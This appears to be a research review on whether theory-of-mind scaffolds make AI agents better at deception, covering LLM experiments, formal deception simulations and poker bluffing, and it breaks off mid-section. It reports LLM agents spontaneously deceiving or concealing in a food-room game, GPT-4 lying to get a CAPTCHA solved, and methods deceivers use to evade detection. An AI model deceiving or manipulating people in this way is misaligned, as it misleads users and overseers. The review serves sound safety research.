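# Does explicit modeling of others make AI agents better at deception and manipulation?

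## What explicit modeling of others is, and how its effect on deception is measured

Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and using those attributions to predict or influence what they do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then mostly in children. AI researchers now study it in large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and in agents, which are programs that let such a model choose actions. Some agents must write down what another party believes, or what that party believes about them, before they act. Designers usually add this step for benign reasons, such as helping a tutor or teammate work better by considering what others know. It might also make an agent better at bluffing, hiding its role or steering others.

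The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, trace to work by Wimmer and Perner in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child with a theory of mind answers "in the basket", because Sally did not see the move. To answer correctly, the child has to track both where the ball is and where Sally thinks it is.

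Beliefs can be about other beliefs. First-order modeling concerns what another person thinks, as when a card player thinks "she believes her pair of kings is the best hand." Second-order modeling concerns what the other person thinks about the player, as in "she believes I expect her to fold." *Logic in the Lab* (2013) limits zero-order reasoning to plain facts about the world, such as which cards are in one's hand.

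Authors number these levels differently, which can cause confusion when comparing papers. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, counts every mental state in the chain, including the speaker's own, so the player's second sentence contains three "orders of intentionality". Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, start their count lower and would put the same sentence at depth one.

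### What a scaffold adds

A plain prompt contains a description of the situation and a request for an action. A chain-of-thought prompt also instructs the model to write out steps before answering, but doesn't specify what the steps should be about. A scaffold is the set of prompts, memory and program code around a language model that organizes its reasoning without changing its weights. A scaffold for explicit other-modeling has the model answer a specific question about the other party, such as what she holds or what she will do next, then stores the answer and feeds it into a later step.

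*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) compares agents with and without explicit opponent modeling in 50-round matches of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point for matching the opponent's choice and loses one otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. In one version the model returns only its choice. In the other it first fills in an estimate of the opponent's strategy, a prediction of the next move and the best reply to it. Against a programmed opponent that itself models how others learn, the extra fields raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points a match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). Its score as seeker rose by 1.7, which is within the noise. Explicit modeling can evidently also hurt. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, scored 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider with such fields against a very simple opponent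 that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss. This comparison is weaker because the prompts and runtimes also differed and the instruction to the hider was ambiguous.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompting a model to think about another player helps more than ordinary chain of thought. It compared three prompts in one coordination game: a direct prompt, a step-by-step prompt, and a theory-of-mind prompt to reflect on the other player's identity and knowledge. Two models, each with an assigned profession, had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In the hardest condition, neither knew the other's profession, so the sensible choice was the word unrelated to either. Most models managed this in only one to three of ten games with the theory-of-mind prompt, and almost never with the other two. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro,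 which did nearly perfectly in the easier conditions, struggled without the theory-of-mind prompt. Weaker models also tended to contradict information in the prompt when reasoning about the other player.

An agent without a scaffold isn't required to model others but may do so anyway, so comparing it with a scaffolded agent doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of modeling. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found statements of the form "the opponent expects me to choose X" in ordinary chains of thought, and found more of them in models that reasoned to greater strategic depth. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, reviews studies that decoded other people's beliefs from a model's internal activations, without any written statement of those beliefs.

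*Readable Minds* (2026) varied whether poker agents had memory and whether they had expert knowledge of the game. Agents with memory learned to predict their opponents, and some reasoned about what the opponents thought of them. Agents without memory stayed at the lowest level of modeling in every run. Only agents with memory used a model of the opponent to deceive. This result is partly due to the design, since an agent that forgets every hand can't build a picture of a particular player.

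The last link, from stored answer to action, is the hardest to verify. Xie and colleagues point out that a prediction written before a choice need not have caused it. An ablation, which removes one component and measures what changes, can test whether it did. When they gave one of their trained models shuffled belief statements instead of the true ones, some individual moves changed, but the model's forecasts of its opponent did not get clearly worse.

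Wagner and colleagues also criticize the whole approach. To use theory of mind, an agent must first decide whether, and how deeply, to model the other party, and then infer what that party believes. Add-on modules make the first decision in advance. That is fine in poker, but among cooperating agents, deep modeling can lead an agent to suspect harm where there is none.

### Deception and its neighbors

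Deception is causing another party to hold a false belief in order to gain by it. An agent can deceive with a lie, a misleading truth, or a large bet on a weak hand. Concealment is keeping others from inferring a fact, such as one's role or cards, and a player can do it by saying nothing. Persuasion is any change of belief or behavior through communication, including sound argument. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits the target's reasoning, and measuring it in people is a separate problem.

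The measured rate of deception can depend heavily on how deception is defined. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a choice of four rooms, three with food and one "death room" where an agent loses a point, and told only one agent which room to avoid. Food is worth most to an agent that has a room to itself. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 100% (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6), but these figures count omission as deception. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, which few people would hesitate to call deception. Grok 4.6 kept quiet or endorsed a plan that sent someone else there in 69% of its runs, and the runs in which it kept quiet are concealment.

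Nobody had instructed the informed agent to deceive, so the experiment measured propensity, which is how often a system tries to deceive. Capability is how well it deceives when it tries. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities can perform differently because their propensities differ. There is evidence of both the capability and the propensity to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the old ape-language studies, describes it as well established that models deceive when instructed to, and cites cases where they seem to do so spontaneously.

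A game that assigns an agent the role of liar measures its capability to deceive but almost nothing about its propensity to do so. A scaffold could affect either. Casey and colleagues found a sign of this without using a scaffold. When they told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception collapsed in six of the eight models. The informed agent had the same secret and payoffs as before, but the others now knew that someone had the secret. The models may already have been weighing the risk of exposure, or the added sentence may simply have worked as a hint to share.

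### Why modeling others might help a deceiver

To plant a false belief on purpose, an agent must represent a belief that differs from its own and plan to make someone else hold it. Keller and Eisenmann take this argument from Wimmer and Perner, who regarded deceptive action as a sign of theory of mind for this reason. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, accordingly lists theory of mind among the capabilities a model needs before it can deceive. Some researchers build this assumption into their experiments. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), an agent that models its rival sends misleading cues. An agent that does not model its rival heads straight for the reward, and its designers gave it no way to deceive.

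This establishes at most a precondition. It does not show that an agent lies better when it writes down the other party's beliefs, or writes down more of them. The model may already represent those beliefs internally, which would make writing them down redundant, or it may get them wrong and act on the mistake. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose much better when given the opponent's true beliefs, but asking it to report those beliefs itself did not reliably improve its forecasts. An agent can also learn a bluff that works, through imitation or reward, without understanding why it works.

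There is some evidence that the abilities to infer others' beliefs and to deceive them at least improve together. *Playing Along* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to mislead an attacker in conversation. When the prompt gave no strategic hints, rewarding only correct guesses about the attacker's beliefs raised the rate of successful deception from 28.0% to 34.7%. Rewarding only successful deception raised accuracy about beliefs from 26.0% to 39.3%. These gains came from training, so they may not apply to scaffolds, which don't change the model's weights.

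Street's 2024 survey covers deception as one of a wider set of opportunities and risks. A model that infers intentions could work out whether a user who says "Help me file my tax return" wants an adviser, help with the form or a lesson in how taxes work. It could also pitch an explanation at the right level. The same sensitivity to what a user knows makes it possible to mislead them, and Street cites GPT-4 getting a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a visual impairment. Street is particularly worried about selective omission, since users can hardly notice what an answer leaves out. Street also warns that answers may please users now at the expense of their longer-term aims, and that people may grow dependent on a system that seems to understand them.

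For groups, Street suggests that an agent that models others could mediate between co-writers or negotiators who want different things. In humans, children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but "ringleader" bullies also have a better theory of mind than their followers and victims. Simulated negotiators score higher when they use higher-order theory of mind. Street concludes from this that the risk of an agent deceiving or out-negotiating its users grows with the accuracy and order of its inferences, and that unequal access to such agents would seriously disadvantage some people.

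Much of this is extrapolation from children and simple simulations, and Street asks for experiments to test it. It also assumes that the models infer correctly. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, found that open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral did worse as the belief questions got harder, and concluded that none of them was capable of scheming. Reading-comprehension tests are weak evidence for that conclusion. By mid-2026 the assumption held for only some models. In the study by Rocca and colleagues, including Street, only the strongest systems kept track of who knew what. Weak results from small open models therefore offer little reassurance about frontier models.

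### One-sided gain and universal adoption

Street's worry about unequal access applies when one party has the scaffold and the other doesn't. Giving everyone the scaffold can have the opposite effect, making deception less successful.

Let W(d, r) be the deceiver's win rate. Set d to 1 if the deceiver has the scaffold and to 0 if not, and set r in the same way for the target. The one-sided gain is W(1, r) − W(0, r). The effect of universal adoption is W(1, 1) − W(0, 0). Here are some invented numbers:

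| Deceiver's win rate | Target without scaffold (r = 0) | Target with scaffold (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver without scaffold (d = 0) | 50% | 35% |
| Deceiver with scaffold (d = 1) | 62% | 44% |

The deceiver gains 12 points from the scaffold against an unequipped target and 9 against an equipped one. Yet when both sides adopt it, the deceiver's win rate falls from 50% to 44%. The reason is visible if one splits the total:

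W(1, 1) − W(0, 0) = [W(1, 1) − W(0, 1)] + [W(0, 1) − W(0, 0)]

The first bracket is how much the scaffold helps a deceiver against a target that also has one, +9 points. The second is how much the target's scaffold hurts a deceiver without one, −15 points. Deceivers do worse under universal adoption whenever the second effect is larger than the first. Even then, they might not give the scaffold up, because a deceiver that did so alone would drop from 44% to 35%.

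An experiment that gives explicit modeling only to the deceiver fills in only the left-hand column. The hide-and-seek study is of this type, because its opponents are fixed algorithms. Win rates are also an imprecise measure of deception, since an agent may win by good play that involves no deception. In a negotiation, nobody wins outright, so the payoff has to replace W. Win rates are noisy as well. With 100 games per cell, the standard error of a difference between two win rates near one half is about 7 points, so the 6-point fall in the example would be indistinguishable from zero. It would take roughly 530 games per cell for the 95% interval around a fall of that size to exclude zero.

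Even a solid difference in performance may have little to do with modeling others. A scaffolded agent usually writes more before it acts, and the extra computation alone may improve its play. It may also improve by revising a draft, as in recursive contemplation, a scaffold for hidden-role games. If it runs on a stronger base model than the agents it beats, the experiment mostly compares base models.

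Work on other tasks suggests that extra computation may well explain gains credited to explicit modeling. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) accounted for the computation each reasoning method used and found that a simple baseline, sampling several chains of thought and taking the majority answer, was hard to beat. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that two well-known self-revision methods lost to repeated sampling with equal computation in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) similarly found that, among web-browsing agents, a plain agent allowed more steps had the best average success on all three base models. How far these results carry over to deception is unclear, because majority voting, which works for arithmetic, is hard to apply to bluffing. Comparisons can also be biased against explicit modeling.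 Under a fixed limit of B tokens, a single agent whose scaffold uses C tokens has B − C left for everything else, as *PACE* (2026) sets out, so a tight limit penalizes the scaffold.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, the choice of scaffold alone changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. A result on one base model therefore does not reliably predict the result on another.

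The obvious remedy is a placebo in which the same model gets the same number of calls and a question of the same length about something other than the opponent, such as the cards already played. Observational data are a poor substitute, but they give some reason to want the placebo. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a language model graded the reasoning behind 9,778 moves in strategic games. In the games where private information mattered most, each extra point for reasoning about private information was associated with a gain of 1.15 chips. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such association, but players may think hardest about an opponent when they are already losing, which could hide a benefit.

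## Formal models of deception between agents that reason about each other

The clearest cases of agents deceiving others by modeling them come from simulations without language models. The agents are small programs that calculate their best action, and the researcher sets how deeply each one reasons about the other. The belief behind an action is a variable in the program, so researchers know whether the agent used it.

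### Beliefs about beliefs

Many of these simulations build on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty. The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended this to the interactive POMDP (IPOMDP), in which the agent is also uncertain about another agent's "type". This type consists of the other agent's persona (mainly what it wants) and its beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent.

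After seeing the other agent take action a, the agent revises its probability for each type θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

An agent uses theory of mind to calculate P(a | θ), the probability that another agent of type θ takes action a. It has to simulate the other agent's reasoning, which may include a simulation of the first agent.

The nesting must stop at some level, which is called the agent's depth of mentalizing. An agent at depth −1 has no model of others and treats their actions as part of the environment. An agent at depth 0 assumes the other is at depth −1 and infers what it wants from what it does. An agent at depth 1 assumes the other is at depth 0, so it also tracks what the other has inferred about it. Depth 0 roughly corresponds to first-order modeling and depth 1 to second-order modeling. In the simplest version of the hierarchy, every agent assumes its counterpart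 is exactly one level below it.

A shallow agent can't correctly model a deeper one, because it would have to model an agent that contains a complete model of it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that shallow agents are bound to be manipulated by deeper ones unless they get help from outside the hierarchy.

### The buyer's decoy

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) shows how such manipulation can arise in a game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, earning its value to the buyer minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and knows both distances, but not the buyer's tastes, and then sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then purchases one, earning its value minus its price, and the seller earns the price. The two values add up to 10,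 as do the two distances and the two prices.

A buyer at depth −1 takes whatever is best at each stage and so reveals its preferences, which a seller at depth 0 exploits. Suppose an apple is eight steps away and an orange is two. Only a buyer who values the apple at 8 or more would normally walk to it, so the seller prices the apple just under 8.

A buyer at depth 1 simulates the seller's calculation for each fruit it might take. If the apple is very close, the buyer takes it even when it much prefers the orange, because a long walk to the orange would reveal how much it wants one. The seller wrongly concludes that the buyer likes apples, and charges less for the orange. The buyer also distorts its choices in less extreme layouts. When the apple is seven steps away, the buyer starts to favor it only at a value of about 7.5, whereas an honest buyer would switch at 7.

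The decoy is deception because the buyer gains from the seller's false belief. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. The decoy isn't a lie by this definition, because the buyer never makes a false statement.

An invented example with simpler rules shows when a decoy pays. A buyer values item A at 10 and item B at 6, and both cost 4. The buyer purchases one of them now and returns later, when only A is on sale. A trusting seller raises A to 9 if the buyer chose A, and leaves it at 4 if the buyer chose B. A skeptical seller charges 7 for A whatever the buyer chose. The buyer's total earnings are:

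| Seller | Buyer chooses A first (honest) | Buyer chooses B first (decoy) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 6 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Skeptical | 6 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

With a trusting seller, the buyer gives up 4 in the first purchase by choosing the decoy and saves 5 in the second. In general, a decoy benefits the buyer when the resulting price cut is larger than the value given up. A skeptical seller offers no price cut, so the buyer does better by being honest. The seller then earns 11 over the two sales instead of the 8 that a deceived seller earns. But if the buyer would have been honest anyway, skepticism leaves the seller worse off, since a trusting seller would have earned 13.

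In the simulated game, a depth-2 seller is skeptical of some choices because it calculates that a depth-1 buyer will take a very close apple regardless of taste. It learns nothing from that choice and leaves its prices alone. It still learns from choices that a buyer would lose a lot by faking. A buyer who passes up a nearby orange for a distant apple probably wants the apple, and the seller prices it accordingly.

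A buyer at depth 3 can therefore manage only small deceptions, when the fruits are about equally far away. It mostly has to act like the depth-1 buyer, because the suspicious seller would otherwise overcharge it for its favorite fruit. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of depth level off, at least in settings like this one.

They measure how much the buyer's first choice reveals about its tastes by the mutual information between the two, which is zero if the choice reveals nothing. Increasing the buyer's depth from −1 to 1 lowers this substantially, but increasing it to 3 lowers it only slightly further, and only in some layouts. They measure the seller's trust by how far seeing choice a shifts its beliefs about the buyer's tastes r, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p(r | a) ‖ p(r)). This is zero when the seller disregards the choice.

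The buyer's decoy follows from its goal of maximizing its own earnings and its model of the seller. Nobody programmed it to deceive or rewarded it for hiding its tastes. Alon and colleagues emphasize that theory of mind leads to deception only when the payoffs also set the two parties at odds. In a cooperative game, an agent that can predict another's inferences has reason to make its intentions easier to read.

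### The cost of too much depth

The skeptical seller does well because it faces the kind of buyer it expects. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the iterated ultimatum game to study what happens when an agent reasons too deeply for its counterpart. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

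The simplest senders are either random or responsive. A random sender makes random offers and ignores the response. A responsive sender first offers zero, then raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance, within limits. A receiver at depth 0 can usually tell which type it faces by the opening offer. It refuses a responsive sender's low offers until they improve, but takes any acceptable offer from a random sender because refusing wouldn't change the next one.

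A sender at depth 1 exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which leads the receiver to conclude that the offers are random, and then offering the minimum for the rest of the game. The receiver doesn't detect the deception, because a random sender is just as likely to produce a string of identical low offers as any other particular string. A receiver at depth 2 does detect it, and also bluffs in return by refusing low offers as if it were harder to please than it is.

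The same depth is a handicap against a simpler sender. The depth-2 receiver allows for the possibility that a deceiver is imitating randomness, so it takes five rounds on average to recognize a truly random sender, while the depth-0 receiver takes two. Wagner and colleagues warn about this sort of unfounded suspicion.

The depth-2 receiver does even worse with a simple responsive sender, but for a different reason. It expects a strategic sender to open with a higher offer, so it mistakes the low offers for random ones and accepts most of them. The sender would raise its offers only after a refusal, so the receiver never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

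Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible explanation of paranoia, which psychologists often attribute to too little theory of mind rather than too much. They did not test the proposal on human participants. In their model, random behavior alone did not cause the suspicion. When they made all the strategic agents more erratic, the depth-2 receiver interpreted a random sender's offers as unintentional noise.

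Part of the problem is that each agent assumes the other always reasons exactly one level below it. An agent that considered several possible levels at once might recognize that a sender is simple, although it would need more computation.

### Deterring a deeper deceiver

The ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP) is designed for an agent that reasons too shallowly to model the opponent deceiving it. The agent checks whether any type of opponent it knows about would plausibly behave this way. If none would, it changes its policy, without trying to work out what the deceiver is doing.

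It applies two tests to each type. The typicality test compares the opponent's actions with those the type would produce. If the actions in different rounds are independent, the agent compares the observed frequency F(a) of each action with its expected frequency F_θ(a), and requires that

|F(a) − F_θ(a)| ≤ δ · F_θ(a)

where δ sets the tolerance. If actions depend on earlier rounds, the agent instead simulates 200 sequences of play by that type and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. The real sequence has to compress about as well as the simulated ones, with a ratio between their δ and 1 − δ percentiles. A long run of identical offers fails because it compresses too well to look random.

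The reward test compares the agent's own earnings with what it would expect to have earned against that type. Its total so far must lie between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of simulated totals. A type that fails either test in any round is ruled out permanently:

f_t(θ) = f_{t−1}(θ) AND typical(θ) AND reward as expected(θ)

Once f is false for every type, the agent concludes that its opponent lies outside its model.

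The shallow agent then stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers, a "grim trigger" that leaves both sides with nothing. In a zero-sum game, it plays minimax, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A deceiver that reasons more deeply can simulate the shallow agent and foresee this response, so the threat can deter it.

Alon and colleagues tested the mechanism in both kinds of game. In the ultimatum game without it, the depth-1 sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected and escaped detection. When the mechanism was added, the sender still posed as random but had to vary its offers and keep their average up. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40% in one of the settings the paper illustrates.

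That ratio overstates the result, because it can fall even when the receiver gains nothing. A deceived receiver averaged 0.1 a round. Against a sender willing to keep as little as 0.1, the receiver earned more than this in most settings and twice as much in the best one. Against a sender that insisted on keeping half, the receiver averaged less than 0.1 in all but the most lenient setting, because the mechanism soon ended all agreement. The sender also lost heavily, so the mechanism deterred deception largely by making it unprofitable for both agents.

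False alarms were also common. Against a truly random sender, the chance of a false alarm was below 50% with the most lenient setting and almost 100% with strict ones. Even lenient settings cut the receiver's average from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4. No setting was best against all senders.

The zero-sum game has two possible payoff tables, one of which applies for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which it is, but the column player never does and has to infer it from the row player's moves. Both learn their payoffs only at the end. The entries are what the row player wins and the column player loses:

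| Row player's move | Table 1: Left | Table 1: Middle | Table 1: Right | Table 2: Left | Table 2: Middle | Table 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed but naive row player prefers Top in Table 1 and Bottom in Table 2. A column player at depth 0 infers the table from these moves and picks the column where it loses nothing. If Table 1 applies and the row player is at depth 1, it opens with Bottom. The column player wrongly infers Table 2 and picks Left, and the row player wins 4. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points, close to the 8-point gap when the row player wins 4 and the column player loses 4.

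A column player at depth 2 recognizes the bluff and picks Right, so the row player loses 2 each time it plays Bottom. The row player, which had been the deceiver, now faces an opponent it can't model. With the ℵ mechanism, it detects that a depth-0 player wouldn't play this way and switches to minimax, which in Table 1 means playing Top, also the honest move. The column player's best reply is Middle, and both get zero. The mechanism thus protects whichever player is outmatched, including one that began by deceiving.

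A deceiver that knows the detection rule can stay just within its limits, and one that perfectly imitates a known type would escape detection. But to gain from the imitation, the deceiver has to depart from that type's behavior at some point, so the rule still restricts how much it can gain. Alon and colleagues suggest similar checks on the output of language models, where there is no short list of types to compare against.

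### Arms races and diminishing returns

If deceivers gain by reasoning more deeply than their targets, and targets gain by catching up, both might keep evolving to reason more deeply. Sarkadi (2023) studied this in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* with an "Evolutionary Deception Game", in which agents with different levels of theory of mind deceive others or investigate deception. According to the paper's subtitle, deception drives the emergence of higher-level theory of mind.

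*Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) contrasts this arms race with its own results, in which agents that reason too deeply about others harm themselves. The two findings may be compatible, because evolution can favor an agent that reasons slightly more deeply than its rivals even if everyone ends up no better off once the rivals catch up. Sarkadi studies whole societies, whereas Alon simulates pairs of agents whose depth of reasoning is fixed.

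Evolution doesn't always favor the deepest reasoners. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) simulates the evolution of strategies in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. If both are fully rational and care only about their own payoffs, the first player ends the game at once. In the simulations, strategies with limited reasoning flourished, provided that players could make reasoning mistakes and the later rewards were tempting enough. Error-prone reasoning evolved together with a bias toward optimism.

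Theory of mind is also an imperfect defense when many agents communicate. Alon and colleagues cite simulations by Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi in which deceivers thrived by exploiting opponents that never changed their play, learned in biased ways or acted irrationally.

Negotiation gives agents another use for theory of mind, because they share an interest in reaching a deal but disagree about its terms. In simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017), agents used theory of mind both to infer the other side's goals and to plan their own offers. Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful when the negotiation is unpredictable, according to de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022). This is likely because an agent in a stable setting can predict its counterpart from past behavior, without reasoning about the counterpart's beliefs.

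The same group had simulated four competitive games in 2013 to find where additional orders of theory of mind bring diminishing returns. As in the preference game, most of the benefit came from the first few levels. First- and second-order agents clearly outperformed opponents with less theory of mind, but a third order added comparatively little.

### What the advantage depends on

In these models, how well an agent does depends on its depth relative to its opponent's. The same depth-1 bluff succeeds against a depth-0 column player and fails against one at depth 2. A bigger lead isn't necessarily better, since the depth-2 receiver did badly against the simplest senders. An agent has a reliable advantage only when it is exactly one level ahead, as its model of the opponent assumes.

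Part of this result is true by definition. The ℵ-IPOMDP paper sets four conditions for deception: the deceiver benefits, the target forms a false belief, the belief leads the target to act against its own interest, and the deceiver reasons more deeply than the target. The last condition excludes bluffs that an agent learned by trial and error, so the models can't show that deception requires deeper reasoning. Alon and colleagues mention that Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, learned to withhold information strategically without an explicit model of its opponents.

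The amount of computation also grows quickly with depth. If there are M possible models of the other agent, an agent at depth k has to solve about M^k planning problems. With three models, that is 3 problems at depth 1 and 27 at depth 3. Human players average about 1.6 levels, according to one estimate cited by Alon and colleagues. A language model can write a sentence about nested beliefs with very little computation, but it hasn't solved these planning problems and the sentence may be wrong.

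The simulated agents are rarely at risk of this kind of error. They update their beliefs by exact rules, see every action, and know both the structure of the payoffs and every type of opponent their model allows. They are uncertain only about private facts such as the other agent's preferences. A deceiver that reasons one level deeper than its target can therefore work out the target's beliefs almost perfectly.

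Suppose the buyer in the invented example isn't sure which seller it faces and gives probability q to the skeptical one. Honesty then earns 7 + 2q on average and the decoy earns 8 − 3q. The decoy is therefore better only if q is below 0.2, meaning the buyer must be more than 80% sure that the seller will be fooled.

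## Written scenarios and card games: inducing false beliefs in one opponent

The simulated buyer could calculate how likely a seller was to fall for its decoy, but a language model has to judge this from a description of the situation. The simplest test of this ability is to give the model a short written scenario and ask what it would do.

Suppose Sally knows that a ball is in the box, Anne wants to take the ball, and Sally can point either to the box or to the basket. In a first-order deception task, Anne trusts Sally, so Sally should point to the basket. In a second-order task, Anne expects a lie and Sally knows it. Pointing to the basket would now send Anne to the box, so Sally has to mislead her by truthfully pointing to the box. A model that always picks the false answer would pass every first-order task and fail every second-order one, and a model that always tells the truth would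 do the reverse. To pass both, a model has to consider how Anne will take the hint.

*Readable Minds* cites Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2024) as evidence that language models deceive in prompted scenarios. It also objects that such tests score a single response to an isolated story, whereas people keep revising their views of each other as they interact. Critics add that a model may pass them by matching patterns from its training data.

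### Planting a belief without speaking

A harder test requires the model to produce the false belief itself. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with. The model could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms and containers, and change an object's state, such as the temperature of a minibar. It could not persuade characters by talking to them, which rules out persuasion that works without any model of the listener's mind.

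For instance, the model could give Sally a false belief about the ball by sending her out before moving it. Some goals were second-order. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava thinks the coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model could show them both the machine there, send Liam away, and move it while Ava watches.

Slater and colleagues built 120 such goals by combining up to three simpler ones, and set each in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Of the resulting 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief. They also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model read a story where the goal had already come about and had to answer every question about who believed what. The results on the false-belief tasks were:

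| Model | Answered all the questions | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at stating the characters' beliefs but could bring those beliefs about in only a third of the tasks. For the three models in the middle of the table, then, the main difficulty was planning a series of events that would lead to the beliefs, rather than describing them. A scaffold that only has such a model write down what others believe may not address its main weakness.

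GPT-5, by contrast, did about equally well on both versions, but often not on the same tasks. It passed 74 tasks only by acting and 62 only by answering the questions, so its answers to belief questions did not reliably predict which beliefs it could induce. Slater and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks presented in that form.

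GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the human participants, who did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 40 participants had each passed two practice tasks and used a drag-and-drop interface. They had no special expertise and little reason to try hard, so they don't represent the best that people can do. Their success varied less across settings than that of any model able to do the task, which may mean the models rely more on verbal associations.

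All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of those on a true-belief task. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, since models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. This isn't very reassuring, because the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model tested. False beliefs are also harder to produce for the mundane reason that the model has to control what a character does not see as well as what the character sees.

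The test measures capability under very easy conditions, because the characters go wherever the model sends them without questioning it. Slater and colleagues assigned the goals, so the test doesn't measure propensity.

### What a bluff is worth

In poker the target resists, and a false belief has a price. Suppose the pot holds 4 chips and a player has a hand that is sure to lose if the opponent calls. The player can give up and earn nothing more, or bet 2 chips as a bluff. If the opponent folds, the player wins the 4 chips in the pot. If the opponent calls, the player loses the 2 chips. When the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff earns on average

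4f − 2(1 − f) = 6f − 2

This is positive if the opponent folds more than one time in three. In general, a bluff of size B into a pot of size P is profitable when f is greater than B / (P + B). On average, the bluff in the example earns 1 chip against an opponent who folds half the time and loses 0.8 against one who folds a fifth of the time.

A model of the opponent is valuable if it helps the player tell these cases apart. Suppose half of all opponents fold 50% of the time and the other half fold 20% of the time. Bluffing everyone earns 0.1 chips on average, and bluffing no one earns nothing. A player who always identifies the opponent's type correctly bluffs only those who fold often, and earns 0.5 on average. A player who always gets the type wrong loses 0.4. If the player is right with probability a, the average is 0.9a − 0.4. This beats bluffing everyone only when a is above 5/9, or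 about 56%, so a model that is barely better than guessing doesn't help.

To estimate f, the player has to consider what the opponent is likely to hold, which is first-order modeling. The player also needs second-order modeling, because f depends on what the opponent thinks a bet means. An opponent who believes the player bets only with good cards will fold more often, and one who has caught a few bluffs will fold less often.

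An opponent can also make such estimates worthless by folding exactly a third of the time. The bluff then earns zero on average, however accurately the bluffer models the opponent.

### Suspicion-Agent and its opponent models

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) built Suspicion-Agent, a scaffold that has GPT-4 make these estimates in words. They tested it mainly in Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. A player wins or loses between 1 and 14 chips in a single game.

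The scaffold works in steps, most of which are separate prompts to the same model:

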